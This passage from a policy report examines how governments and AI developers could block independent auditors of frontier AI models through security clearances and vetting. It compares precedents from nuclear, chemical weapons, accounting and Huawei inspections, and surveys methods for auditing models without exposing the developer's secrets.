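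*Webster v. Doe*, decided a few months after *Egan*, left some room for such a claim. The CIA had dismissed an employee after he told the agency he was gay. The Supreme Court held that judges could not review whether the dismissal served the national interest, because the law left that question to the CIA's director. But they could hear his claim that the dismissal violated the Constitution, because Congress had not clearly barred them from doing so. An auditor could likewise argue that refusing a clearance to punish a published report violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

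That argument has become harder to make in Washington, where many suits against federal agencies are heard. In *Lee v. Garland* (2024), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, refused to hear constitutional claims by an FBI agent who had lost his clearance. An essay in the Stanford Law Review symposium *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II* argues that *Lee* "effectively seals" the safety valve that *Egan* and *Webster* had preserved.

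### The lawyers who lost their clearances

In March 2025 President Trump ordered every agency to revoke the clearances of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, and of others including Joe Biden, Kamala Harris and Hillary Clinton, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026). Law & Crime's *Whistleblower attorney targeted by Trump appears before DC Circuit* reports that Zaid's lawyer later told the D.C. Circuit that Zaid had received no notice, interview, investigation or chance to appeal.

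Zaid sued, and on 23 December 2025 Judge Amir Ali ruled in his favour. Zaid regained his access in January, but the ruling left the government free to revoke his clearance for other reasons through its normal process. The Justice Department appealed, arguing that decisions about access to secrets belong to the executive branch and that courts may not second-guess them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid’s security clearance restored* (2026).

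Trump also issued orders against law firms that had opposed him or employed people he regarded as enemies. The orders suspended the firms' clearances, ended federal contracts and barred employees from federal buildings, according to the Associated Press's *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey sued, and all four won in the district courts. In the Perkins Coie case, Judge Beryl Howell concluded that *Egan* did not prevent her from reviewing the suspension. The order had suspended the entire firm's clearances at once, and nobody had first considered whether any particular lawyer was likely to leak secrets, so there was no individual prediction for the court to defer to.

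In March 2026 the government said it would drop its appeals in the law-firm cases and then changed its mind, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. The same three D.C. Circuit judges heard those appeals and Zaid's on 14 May. The government's lawyer told them that courts could not review a revocation even if the president based it on race, religion or someone's refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, as Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal*. When asked what else could stop such abuse, he named impeachment, elections and changes to the law, according to Law & Crime's *Trump DOJ stuns opponent with defense of law firm executive orders*.

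The court could strike down most of the orders but uphold the clearance section. Morgan (2026), in *Perkins Coie v. DOJ Oral Argument*, thought the judges were inclined to strike down most of the orders, but noted that they had asked whether the clearance section could be treated separately. Morgan's organisation had filed a brief supporting the firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Seek to Extend Win Streak in DC Appeal* also treats the clearance section as the part most likely to survive. The cases were apparently still undecided on 19 November, when the firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, discussed what might follow a ruling and said the dispute could reach the Supreme Court (Simson (2026), *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*).

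### An auditor refused after a critical report

The following table applies the rules and cases above to several ways the government might respond to an auditor who publishes a damaging report on a model the Pentagon uses. The last column is inference, because no court has ruled on these facts.

| The government's response | What the auditor could try | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It refuses her clearance under one of the thirteen guidelines | An internal appeal or hearing, then a First Amendment claim | The internal appeal is her best chance. A court would probably cite *Egan* |
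| It suspends the clearances of everyone at her organisation | A First Amendment claim like Perkins Coie's | Good prospects in a district court, but the D.C. Circuit could remove them |
| It decides that she does not need access | A complaint to the agency | Poor. The order makes the decision conclusive |
| It leaves her application pending | A complaint to the agency, or a retaliation claim | Poor, judging by the April 2026 ruling |
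| No agency will sponsor her | Looking for another sponsor | There is nothing to appeal |

If the D.C. Circuit accepts the government's argument in full, courts in that circuit might be unable to intervene even if an official admitted to punishing the auditor for her report. A split ruling could protect her organisation's contracts and its access to federal buildings but not its clearances. A complete victory for the law firms would help her most if the government named her whole organisation in an order. Officials could avoid doing that by opening a file on each auditor and finding something to hold against them individually.

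The case of Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, shows how this could happen. Kendall had criticised the administration in public, and newspapers had quoted him on how quickly it modified a donated Qatari jet for the president's use. On 7 August 2026 the Pentagon announced on social media that it had revoked his clearance, saying he had disclosed classified information about Air Force One. Kendall denies disclosing any. Zaid, who represents him, said the Pentagon had not specified what the information was, according to Military Times' *Former Air Force secretary to join others in lawsuit against White House* (2026). Kendall planned to sue alongside others who had lost clearances since January 2025.

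Kendall's case may be harder to win than Zaid's was, because the Pentagon accused Kendall of a specific security breach. A judge would struggle to assess that accusation without deciding what was classified and whether Kendall had revealed it. An auditor who published the results of a hacking test could face the same accusation, even if everything in the report came from unclassified work.

The closest case from the AI industry involved a developer, Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used two laws to designate the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation and wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for punishing critics (Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). A month later, the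 D.C. Circuit upheld the other 2–1. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and found it reasonable for the Pentagon to worry about models shutting down during military operations (Military Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*).

Neither decision was about a clearance, so *Egan* didn't keep the judges from considering retaliation. Anthropic still lost in the D.C. Circuit. Many clearance holders have been unable to get a court to hear their claims, and an auditor who did could still lose if the government gave a plausible security reason.

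### The law against clearance retaliation

Under 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), officials may not refuse or revoke a person's clearance because that person lawfully reported a violation of law, gross mismanagement, an abuse of authority or a substantial danger to public health or safety. A person who suspects retaliation has 90 days to appeal within the agency, which can correct the decision and pay up to $300,000 in damages. Inspectors general can also review the case and recommend a remedy.

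The law covers agencies' own employees and those of their contractors, subcontractors and grantees. An auditor under contract to CAISSI would therefore be protected. The law would not protect an embedded evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI simply because of that work, since neither company is an agency. Both developers have had government contracts, and an auditor might argue that an audit done under one made her a subcontractor. No court appears to have decided that question.

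Even an auditor who is covered is protected only if she reports her concerns to officials such as inspectors general, agency heads and the congressional intelligence committees. The law does not protect a report posted on an organisation's website, which is how most AI auditors warn the public. It also rules out review by the courts, so the executive branch makes the final decision on whether it retaliated.

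### Vetting appeals in the United Kingdom

British vetting starts with the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, a check of identity, right to work, employment history and criminal record that is not formally a clearance. The main levels above it are the Counter-Terrorist Check, the Security Check for regular access to SECRET material, and Developed Vetting for regular access to TOP SECRET material. Developed Vetting includes a long personal interview. Applicants need a sponsor here too, so a researcher at a non-profit with no government work cannot request vetting on her own.

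In Britain, someone who loses a clearance first appeals within the department or organisation. If that fails, the case can go to the Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which is independent of the department. A legally qualified chair and two other members hear the case and recommend what the department should do. The head of the department makes the final decision but has to consider the panel's advice. The British process offers a more independent second opinion than the American one, in which an agency appoints its own appeal panel.

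The panel hears appeals from civil servants, members of the armed forces and contractors' staff, but not from people refused a clearance while applying for a job. Staff of the intelligence agencies take their complaints to a separate tribunal. A researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute who lost her clearance after criticising a decision could therefore appeal to the panel, but not if she had made the same criticism from outside and then failed vetting for a job at the institute. The exclusion saves the panel from hearing every disappointed applicant, but it also leaves out people new to government work, as most independent AI auditors would be.

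British courts have been more willing to examine these decisions. In *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), an immigration officer lost his clearance after the police arrested two of his relatives, and he claimed religious and racial discrimination. The Supreme Court let an employment tribunal hear the claim while keeping some of the evidence secret from him. A security-cleared lawyer represented his interests in the closed sessions. An American court applying *Egan* might well have refused to hear the claim.

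Tariq's route would not suit an auditor who was refused clearance over a critical report, because that is not discrimination based on race or religion. She could instead ask the High Court to review the decision as unlawful or as a violation of her freedom of expression. British judges can hear such a claim, although they usually give ministers a lot of latitude on national security.

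## How inspectors in other fields have been refused, delayed or protected

The danger of a veto is easier to judge from older fields of inspection, because frontier AI auditing is only a few years old and no AI auditor is known to have lost an audit to a refused clearance. In older fields, gatekeepers have closed an inquiry by refusing clearances, removed some of the most experienced inspectors from a country's nuclear sites, and kept audit inspectors out of China for more than a decade. In some of these fields, governments have also agreed to rules that make refusal harder.

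| Case | Who refused or could refuse | Stated ground | What happened | Rule that was missing or that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department inquiry, 2006 | President Bush | Few people should know about a secret programme | The inquiry closed, then reopened 18 months later | No deadline and no appeal |
| Nuclear inspectors in Iran, 2023 | Iran | Retaliation for Western "political abuses" | Inspections went on without some of the best inspectors | A state can reject inspectors without a valid reason |
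| Nuclear inspectors in Iran, 2025 and 2026 | Iran | Security, after military attacks | Inspectors have not returned to the bombed sites | The final appeal is to a body where Iran's allies have vetoes |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | Any member state | None required | States can reject individuals in advance | No objections once an inspection has been announced |
| US audit inspectors in China, to 2022 | Chinese authorities | Sovereignty and state secrets | Full access in 2022 | Companies faced removal from US stock exchanges |
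| UK evaluation centre for Huawei | Huawei, which paid for it | None, as it did not refuse | The centre's overseers published severe criticism | A government-led board supervised the centre |

### An inquiry that closed because its investigators had no clearances

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without a warrant. The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005. The next month, Rep. Maurice Hinchey and three other members of Congress asked the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, to find out how those lawyers had come to approve it. The office opened an inquiry and began requesting clearances for its staff.

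On 9 May 2006 the US Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility learned that it would not get the security clearances it needed to investigate the department's role in the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, and it closed the inquiry. Its head, H. Marshall Jarrett, told Representative Maurice Hinchey, "We have been unable to make any meaningful progress", in a letter quoted in The Nation's *White House, NSA Block Investigation of Spying* (2006).

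Six weeks later Congress still did not know who had refused the investigators clearance. The House Judiciary Committee's *House Report 109-528* (2006) recommended against a resolution that would have demanded the documents. The majority suggested that the office might have been turned down because assessing a Defense Department programme was outside its role, and noted that the NSA's own inspector general was already reviewing parts of the programme. Twelve dissenting members could not tell whether the NSA or the Justice Department had blocked the investigators. They quoted the office's head from 1975 to 1997, who said his staff had never been denied a clearance.

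The majority's argument was weak. The office had told Hinchey it was examining the role of the department's own lawyers. That was its job, and it could hardly do it without seeing what the lawyers had approved.

In July the attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, told a Senate committee that Bush himself had made the decision. The department explained that the president wanted to strictly limit how many people knew about the programme. That is a legitimate concern, since every extra person makes a leak more likely. But in internal memos that the department released, Jarrett complained that a large team looking for the newspaper's source had received clearances promptly, while the people examining the lawyers had been refused them.

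Nobody had found the investigators untrustworthy, and they had nowhere to appeal. A lawsuit would have been unlikely to succeed, because under *Egan* courts largely defer to the executive on clearances. The office got its clearances in November 2007, within days of Michael Mukasey becoming attorney general, and reopened the inquiry after a delay of 18 months.

### Refusals that Congress has to hear about

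Most large U.S. federal agencies have an inspector general, an official who audits the agency from within. The U.S. Code's *Inspectors General* chapter generally forbids the head of an agency to stop its inspector general from starting or finishing an audit.

The U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to the Inspector General* lets the defence secretary stop an audit by the Pentagon's inspector general, or block access to particular information, if it involves subjects such as intelligence or sensitive operational plans. The secretary must first determine that this is necessary to preserve national security. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell several committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons. The U.S. Code gives the Treasury secretary a similar power.

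The exception still gives the secretary a veto that neither the inspector general nor the committees can overrule. But the secretary has to take personal responsibility for using it, on a limited set of grounds, and legislators who control the department's budget will learn of it. An official who only wants to avoid embarrassment has to invent a security reason and defend it to those legislators.

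If the same deadlines had applied to the Office of Professional Responsibility, Congress would have received the reasons by 8 July 2006. Gonzales named the president as the decision-maker on 18 July, so the rule would have saved only ten days. It would also have given Congress the explanation without a senator having to ask the right question at a hearing. But it would not have brought the investigators back any sooner. And 60 days is too long for an AI auditor who has two weeks before a launch.

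Inspectors general are easier to remove in practice than in law. The president must give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons before dismissing one, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others without that notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

### A privacy board with a right to classified files

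Congress tried to prevent clearance delays when it rebuilt the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board as an independent agency in 2007. The board checks whether counterterrorism programmes respect people's rights. Under the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, agencies must cooperate to give its members and staff clearances "expeditiously", but only "to the extent possible under existing procedures and requirements", and the law sets no deadline. The U.S. Code's *Security clearances for Commission members and staff* uses nearly the same words for commissions that investigate serious accidents in human spaceflight.

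The board's right to information is stronger than its right to clearances. It can see all relevant executive branch records, including classified ones, and interview any federal employee. If it thinks an agency has refused unreasonably, it reports this to the agency's head, who must ensure that the board gets whatever it considers necessary. The law excludes covert operations, and it leaves enforcement to the head of the agency that refused, who may well have approved the refusal.

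The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has shown that people with security clearances can publish unwelcome conclusions. In January 2014, it reported that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records lacked a sound legal basis and should end. Congress ended the collection the following year.

The duty to process clearances quickly did not protect the board's members from dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump removed its three Democratic members, leaving one member on a board that needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer exercise most of its powers. A government that has promised an auditor access can still dismiss the auditor.

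### Iran's power to reject nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not diverting nuclear material to build them. Its inspectors need the consent of the country they inspect. Iran's agreement with the agency, in force since 1974, lets Iran object to an inspector without giving a reason, either when the agency proposes the inspector or at any time afterwards. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals impede its inspections, its director general can take the matter to its board of governors.

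On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors with unusual knowledge of uranium enrichment, which can produce either fuel or material for a bomb. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, the agency's head, Rafael Grossi (2023), said that Iran had now removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. He called the step disproportionate and unprecedented, but admitted that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted it.

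Iran's foreign ministry described the exclusion of the inspectors as retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (2023). Iran made no complaint about the inspectors' conduct. The IAEA's board took no action at its meeting two months later, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*.

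Iran chose to remove inspectors who were especially good at spotting irregularities in an enrichment plant. Others kept visiting its sites, so it could still say that it allowed inspections. A partial veto like this is harder to object to than a complete refusal of access, because the number of inspections may barely change while their quality falls.

The next dispute over individual inspectors began after an inspection of the enrichment plant at Fordow on 14 May 2025, when two inspectors mistakenly took some pages describing its interior back to Vienna instead of leaving them at the site. The IAEA returned the pages on 26 May and apologised. On 14 August Iran objected to both inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) calls the objection unjustified, because the pages contained nothing that compromised the plant's security and the mistake did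 not breach confidentiality.

Iran had more reason to be angry than the agency's account suggests. After the inspection but before Iran objected, the United States and Israel had attacked its nuclear facilities, including Fordow. A description of a plant's interior is much more useful to an air force than to a business rival. Reasonable people could disagree about whether two careless inspectors deserved to be excluded, but under the agreement only Iran could decide.

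### From refused inspectors to closed sites

The June 2025 attacks on Iran turned a dispute about individual inspectors into one about access to whole facilities. The IAEA itself first interrupted inspections, withdrawing all its inspectors for their safety by the end of the month. Iran then enacted a law on 2 July suspending cooperation.

In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for resuming inspections, and by 19 November, according to the IAEA (2025), inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had missed. The next day the IAEA's board passed a resolution asking for detailed reports on Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. Newsday (2026) reported that between June 2025 and February 2026 Iran let inspectors into each undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant still under construction.

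Even that limited access shrank after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in early June and have had no access to any other declared facility since the attacks resumed. Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September but went nowhere else, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026).

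The most serious gap concerns uranium enriched to 60%, close to the roughly 90% used in weapons. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it when the first attacks began. Under its own standards, the agency should check highly enriched uranium every month. By November 2026, it had been unable to track Iran's stock for about 18 months and could not say how much remained or where it was.

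Iran argues that normal inspections are legally and practically impossible under attack, and inconsistent with its essential security. It also points out that Israel attacked in June 2025, the day after the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Four Western governments replied in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that, according to the IAEA, no technical or nuclear safety problem prevents inspectors from reaching the damaged sites.

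Iran is keeping inspectors out partly because of a well-founded fear of another attack, but it is also using access as a bargaining chip. Grossi said in September that Iran would not cooperate until there was a wider political agreement, according to Mint's *Iran Nuclear Impasse Deepens After US Wins UN Watchdog Vote* (2026). In November a deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not enter the damaged facilities until the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) reports.

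The formal remedy was slow. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach on 12 June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites, but did not report the breach to the UN Security Council until 9 September 2026. The vote was 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against the resolution and can veto action in the Security Council, so The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called concrete measures unlikely.

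### Deemed acceptance for chemical weapons inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, gives governments less room to delay. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The rules for approving them work like this:

1. The OPCW sends each member state a list of proposed inspectors with their nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience.
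2. A state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone on it in writing. It may give a reason but doesn't have to.
3. Anyone the state has not rejected by then counts as accepted. This is deemed acceptance.
4. A state can change its mind about an inspector later, but the objection takes effect only after another 30 days.
5. Once the OPCW has notified a state of an inspection, the state may not remove anyone named on the team for that inspection.

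Under deemed acceptance, silence helps the inspector. A ministry that never gets round to reading the list has approved everyone on it.

The ban on late objections deals with a different trick, which is inventing a problem with an inspector after an inspection is announced. If the OPCW announces an inspection of a plant and names five inspectors, one of them a specialist in nerve agents, the state cannot then object to the specialist. It had to object when it received the list of inspectors, before it knew which plant the specialist would visit or what the team would be looking for.

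These rules limit when a state can object to an inspector but not its reasons for objecting, so a government could reject every nerve agent specialist on the list as soon as the list arrived. The Convention does require each state to accept enough inspectors to keep inspections running. If refusals hinder inspections, the OPCW's director-general refers the problem to its Executive Council of member states. As in Iran's case, a political body then has to decide whether to act.

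The IAEA's optional Additional Protocol also has a deemed acceptance rule, under which a state accepts a new inspector if it doesn't reject them within three months. Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. Even if it had not, the rule would not have protected the inspectors removed in 2023, because a state can still ask for an accepted inspector's removal.

A state can also get around a good approval rule by withholding something else an inspector needs, such as a visa. The Chemical Weapons Convention obliges members to issue visas to accepted inspectors, but in 2021 Syria refused one to an expert on the OPCW team examining gaps in its chemical weapons declaration. The next round of talks, planned for that spring, had not taken place by the end of 2022. The OPCW could have sent a team sooner without the expert, but that would have let Syria decide who was on it.

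### Managed access

Military bases and chemical factories contain many secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states protect these secrets through managed access, which means inspection under agreed protective measures. The procedure is most detailed for challenge inspections, in which one member state asks the OPCW to inspect a site in another at short notice.

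The inspected state may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit chemical analysis to checking for particular listed substances, so that a sample doesn't reveal a company's recipe. In exceptional cases it may let only individual inspectors into a room. It may also have inspectors choose a set number of buildings at random instead of visiting them all. Because the inspectors choose, the state can't steer them towards buildings with no evidence of a violation.

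A state that uses these measures must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspected violation. For example, it can lift part of a cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway.

The inspected state must also provide access inside the perimeter of the site within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to cancel it because it considers the inspection frivolous or abusive. The Council has 12 hours to do so and needs a three-quarters majority, and neither the requesting state nor the inspected state may vote.

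On paper, the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections offer the best protection against a veto in any of these fields. They are largely untested, because no state requested one in the Convention's first 25 years. The OPCW has carried out thousands of routine inspections, but these are a much easier test of managed access because they take place at declared sites whose owners expect them.

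A state can also agree to inspections in a treaty but keep a veto in a little-read domestic law. The law that Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten US national security interests, although the Convention has no such exception.

### Chinese audit firms and the threat of delisting

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, wherever those firms are. For more than a decade China did not let it properly inspect firms there. Chinese authorities cited national sovereignty and the risk of exposing state secrets in audit papers. In 2013 the PCAOB signed an agreement with them on sharing documents for investigations. The agreement carried no penalty for failing to cooperate, and the PCAOB later complained that China was not cooperating enough.

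The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government's position prevented the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) from inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that it could not fully inspect firms in mainland China or Hong Kong. More than 200 Chinese companies were at risk of losing their American listings.

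On 26 August 2022, about 20 months after the law passed, China signed a new agreement under which the PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete, unredacted audit papers, could keep the information they needed, and could interview anyone involved in the audits. They could view but not keep some sensitive details, such as personal data.

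The PCAOB tested the agreement by sending more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. They inspected eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. On 15 December, after these inspections, the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was obstructing it. Two weeks later Congress shortened the law's deadline from three years to two, which made any new obstruction riskier for China.

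The inspectors had reason to worry. In May 2023, the PCAOB reported serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits it inspected. It also finds faults in other countries, including the United States, but a firm that inspectors can't examine has little reason to fear that anyone will notice its mistakes.

This is the strongest evidence that a penalty can win inspectors access they were previously refused. China had the same secrecy laws and claims to sovereignty as during the earlier failure, but refusal now carried a penalty. However, five large state-controlled companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced on 12 August 2022 that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange, citing commercial reasons. If they had the most sensitive audit papers, China may have made its concession easier by first removing the companies it most wanted to protect.

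### The cleared inspectors that Huawei paid for

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened a centre in Oxfordshire in 2010 to examine the security of products it sold to British networks. The company owned and funded the centre and employed its staff, who needed Developed Vetting, the highest of the main British clearances. Vetting delayed new recruits' full access but did not stop them from working. According to the centre's overseers, they worked under escort while they waited for clearance, during a probation period of typically six months.

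Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee worried in 2013 that Huawei was largely policing itself through its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Britain. The government responded by giving GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, the leading role in appointing the centre's senior staff. In 2014 it also set up a board to oversee the centre. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. An outside accounting firm checked each year whether the evaluation centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

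The board's reports were blunt, even though Huawei paid for the centre. In 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that Britain had dealt with the national security risks of using Huawei's equipment. In 2019 it reported no material progress on the problems it had raised the year before. The centre still couldn't be confident that the source code it examined was the code running in British networks, because Huawei's process for turning source code into finished software was too disorderly. The National Cyber Security Centre did not think the defects came from interference by the Chinese state.

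Huawei's funding evidently did not suppress the centre's findings, probably because government officials had the main say over senior appointments, the state decided who got a clearance, and a board that Huawei did not lead published the conclusions. Huawei also needed the centre's work more than the centre needed its approval, since closing the centre would have made Huawei's equipment even harder to defend.

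But the findings did not settle what Britain would do. In January 2020 the government decided to allow Huawei a limited role in 5G networks despite two years of severe reports. In July it reversed course and ordered operators to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. The main reason was new American sanctions, which would have forced Huawei to use unfamiliar chips that the centre might not be able to assess.

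### How far the comparisons carry over to an AI developer

The 2006 case closely resembles the situation of an auditor working with classified evidence, such as the results of the cyber tests under Executive Order 14409. It resembles most audits inside a company much less, because the secrets there belong to the developer. OpenAI or Anthropic could still do what Bush did and limit a project to so few people that no auditor is among them, and neither company would have to explain this to Congress. A company's board could copy the Pentagon's rule and require the chief executive to report every refusal to the board in writing, but directors who own shares in the company are less likely to object than legislators from another party.

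An AI developer's refusal should be easier to overcome than Iran's, because Iran is a sovereign state. The IAEA can't send the police to Fordow, but a government with the right law could fine a developer or obtain a court order. However, a developer that has only made a voluntary pledge is less constrained than Iran in one respect. It can let an auditor's contract expire without breaching any agreement, whereas Iran is still bound by its agreement and has faced diplomatic consequences for breaking it.

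Iran's treatment of individual inspectors is the more useful warning. An AI developer could welcome a team from METR but object to the member who understands reinforcement learning best, then cite the rest of the team as proof of its openness. Nobody has shown a developer doing this, but Mother Jones reported that OpenAI approves researchers individually, which would make it possible.

Deemed acceptance would be easy to apply to AI auditors, though not with the Convention's deadlines. A 30-day objection period would last longer than many pre-release tests, so it would have to run before anyone requested an audit. States approve a list of chemical inspectors in advance, and developers could do the same for AI auditors. The field is small enough for a developer to review every serious candidate in a month.

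Managed access applies less well to AI audits. A chemical inspector looking for sarin doesn't need to know how the factory makes its fertiliser, so covering the fertiliser equipment doesn't hinder the inspection. But an AI developer may want to keep secret the same training methods that the auditor needs to examine. Random selection should work better. An auditor could pick 50 training runs at random from a complete list and examine them closely, and the developer could protect the rest without choosing which ones the auditor saw.

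The delisting law's approach might work better on a developer than it did on China, because a developer that refused an auditor would face the penalty itself. The Chinese government refused the inspectors, but the penalty fell on the listed companies, which could only lobby the government to give way. The threat would be harder to make believable, though. Chinese shares were a small part of the American market, and investors could put their money elsewhere. OpenAI would know that barring its models would disrupt hospitals, software companies and probably the government's own ministries.

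Huawei's centre is the closest parallel to embedded evaluation, because its staff worked on a private company's secrets at the company's expense but under outside supervision. It also shows that an auditor with security clearances can still embarrass the company in public. But Britain had no stake in Huawei's success and could exclude it from the country's networks, as it eventually did. The American government has similar leverage over AI developers through its contracts, but officials could use it only if they were willing to give up models that their own staff rely on.

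## Whether secrets can be protected without choosing the auditor

Developers' strongest reason for choosing their auditors is that someone who has learned a training method can't unlearn it. That reason weakens if the auditor never learns the method. Several techniques let an outsider test a model or query a company's records without taking the secrets away, and some prevent the auditor from seeing the secrets at all.

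| Method | What it protects | What it hides from the auditor | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room with the developer's machines | Files, against copying | Nothing that the developer agrees to show | In use |
| Remote interface for deep tests | Model weights | The weights, and anything the interface can't do | Research tools |
| Remote audit | Raw data | Individual records | Pilots on real company data |
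| Confidential computing | The model from the auditor, and the test from the developer | Weights and sometimes code | First test of a proprietary model |
| Proof of model identity | Model weights | The weights | Prototype on a small open model |
| Split team | Material that only one vetted member reads | The evidence, from everyone else on the team | Partial versions in use |

### Secure rooms and the developer's machines

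Under the strictest restrictions, the auditor leaves her phone and laptop outside, works on a computer that can't send files out, and lets the developer check her notes before she takes them home. METR and Redwood Research worked under a milder version of these restrictions when they tested OpenAI's monitoring system in 2026.

A secure room protects large files much better than it protects ideas, which an auditor can remember after she leaves. The developer therefore still has some reason to vet whoever comes in.

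The room also lets the developer watch the audit. A developer that owns the computer can see from its logs which files the auditor opened and work out what she suspects. The European Commission can order a developer to switch off these logs, but a private auditor would have to negotiate for that.

In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) prefer on-site work for deep tests but call it "currently unfeasible", because governments may see foreign inspectors as spies and no international body has the authority to send them. These objections apply mainly to compulsory inspections across borders. Tlaie and Farrell accept that voluntary visits are feasible, and METR's team has worked from office space at Anthropic since October 2026.

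### Deep tests from a distance

An auditor could run many of the same tests through a remote interface. She sends an experiment to the developer's server, which runs it on the model and returns the measurements but never the weights. For example, she could measure how the model's answers change when she adds a steering vector, a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal state in a chosen direction, such as greater caution. She could also look for backdoors using gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to each part of its input.

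Research projects such as the National Deep Inference Fabric already provide tools for examining large models this way. For closed models, however, there was no known outside pilot of white-box access as of January 2026.

Tlaie and Farrell rate threats to remote evaluations on two five-point scales, one for the attacker's resources and the other for how much the threat depends on malicious intent. A foreign government that breaks in to steal weights scores five on both. A key that someone accidentally posts online scores one on both. A disgruntled contractor scores one for resources and five for intent. A background check might catch the contractor, but it would do little to prevent someone from posting a key by accident.

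Slowing the connection is a cheap defence against weight theft. Copying a terabyte of model weights at one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days without interruption, while an auditor's test scores would take only moments to send.

Limiting the auditor's queries weakens the audit more. A developer might allow only certain kinds of query to stop anyone reconstructing the model from detailed measurements. An auditor who notices something odd could then be unable to run the experiment that would explain it. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it, might one day ease this conflict, but Tlaie and Farrell consider it far from ready for modern language models.

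### Remote audits

In a remote audit, the auditor runs code on the data without seeing the data. OpenMined's *Response to OSTP on National AI Priorities* explains how this works. OpenMined is a non-profit that builds software for such audits.

1. The company puts its AI system on a secure server.
2. Other organisations can securely add data about the system's effects on people.
3. The auditor writes and tests code on mock data, which imitates the real data but contains nothing secret.
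4. Once the code has approval, it runs on the real system and data.
5. The auditor receives the answer without seeing the raw data.

In 2023, the French video platform Dailymotion let outside researchers test whether its algorithm favoured suggestive videos. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the researchers submitted their code with an explanation, and Dailymotion reviewed both before letting the code run. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the underlying data, the company could skip an extensive legal review.

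OpenMined and the AI research group EleutherAI have used the same software, PySyft, to investigate a language model's unpublished training data, a use closer to what an AI auditor would want. Outside AI, the UK's Government Digital Service (2025) describes a health-data pilot that runs approved scripts behind two organisations' firewalls and releases only totals and other summaries. The method works on real data, at least for questions that can be answered with a total or an average.

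### Anthropic's pilot with three outside teams

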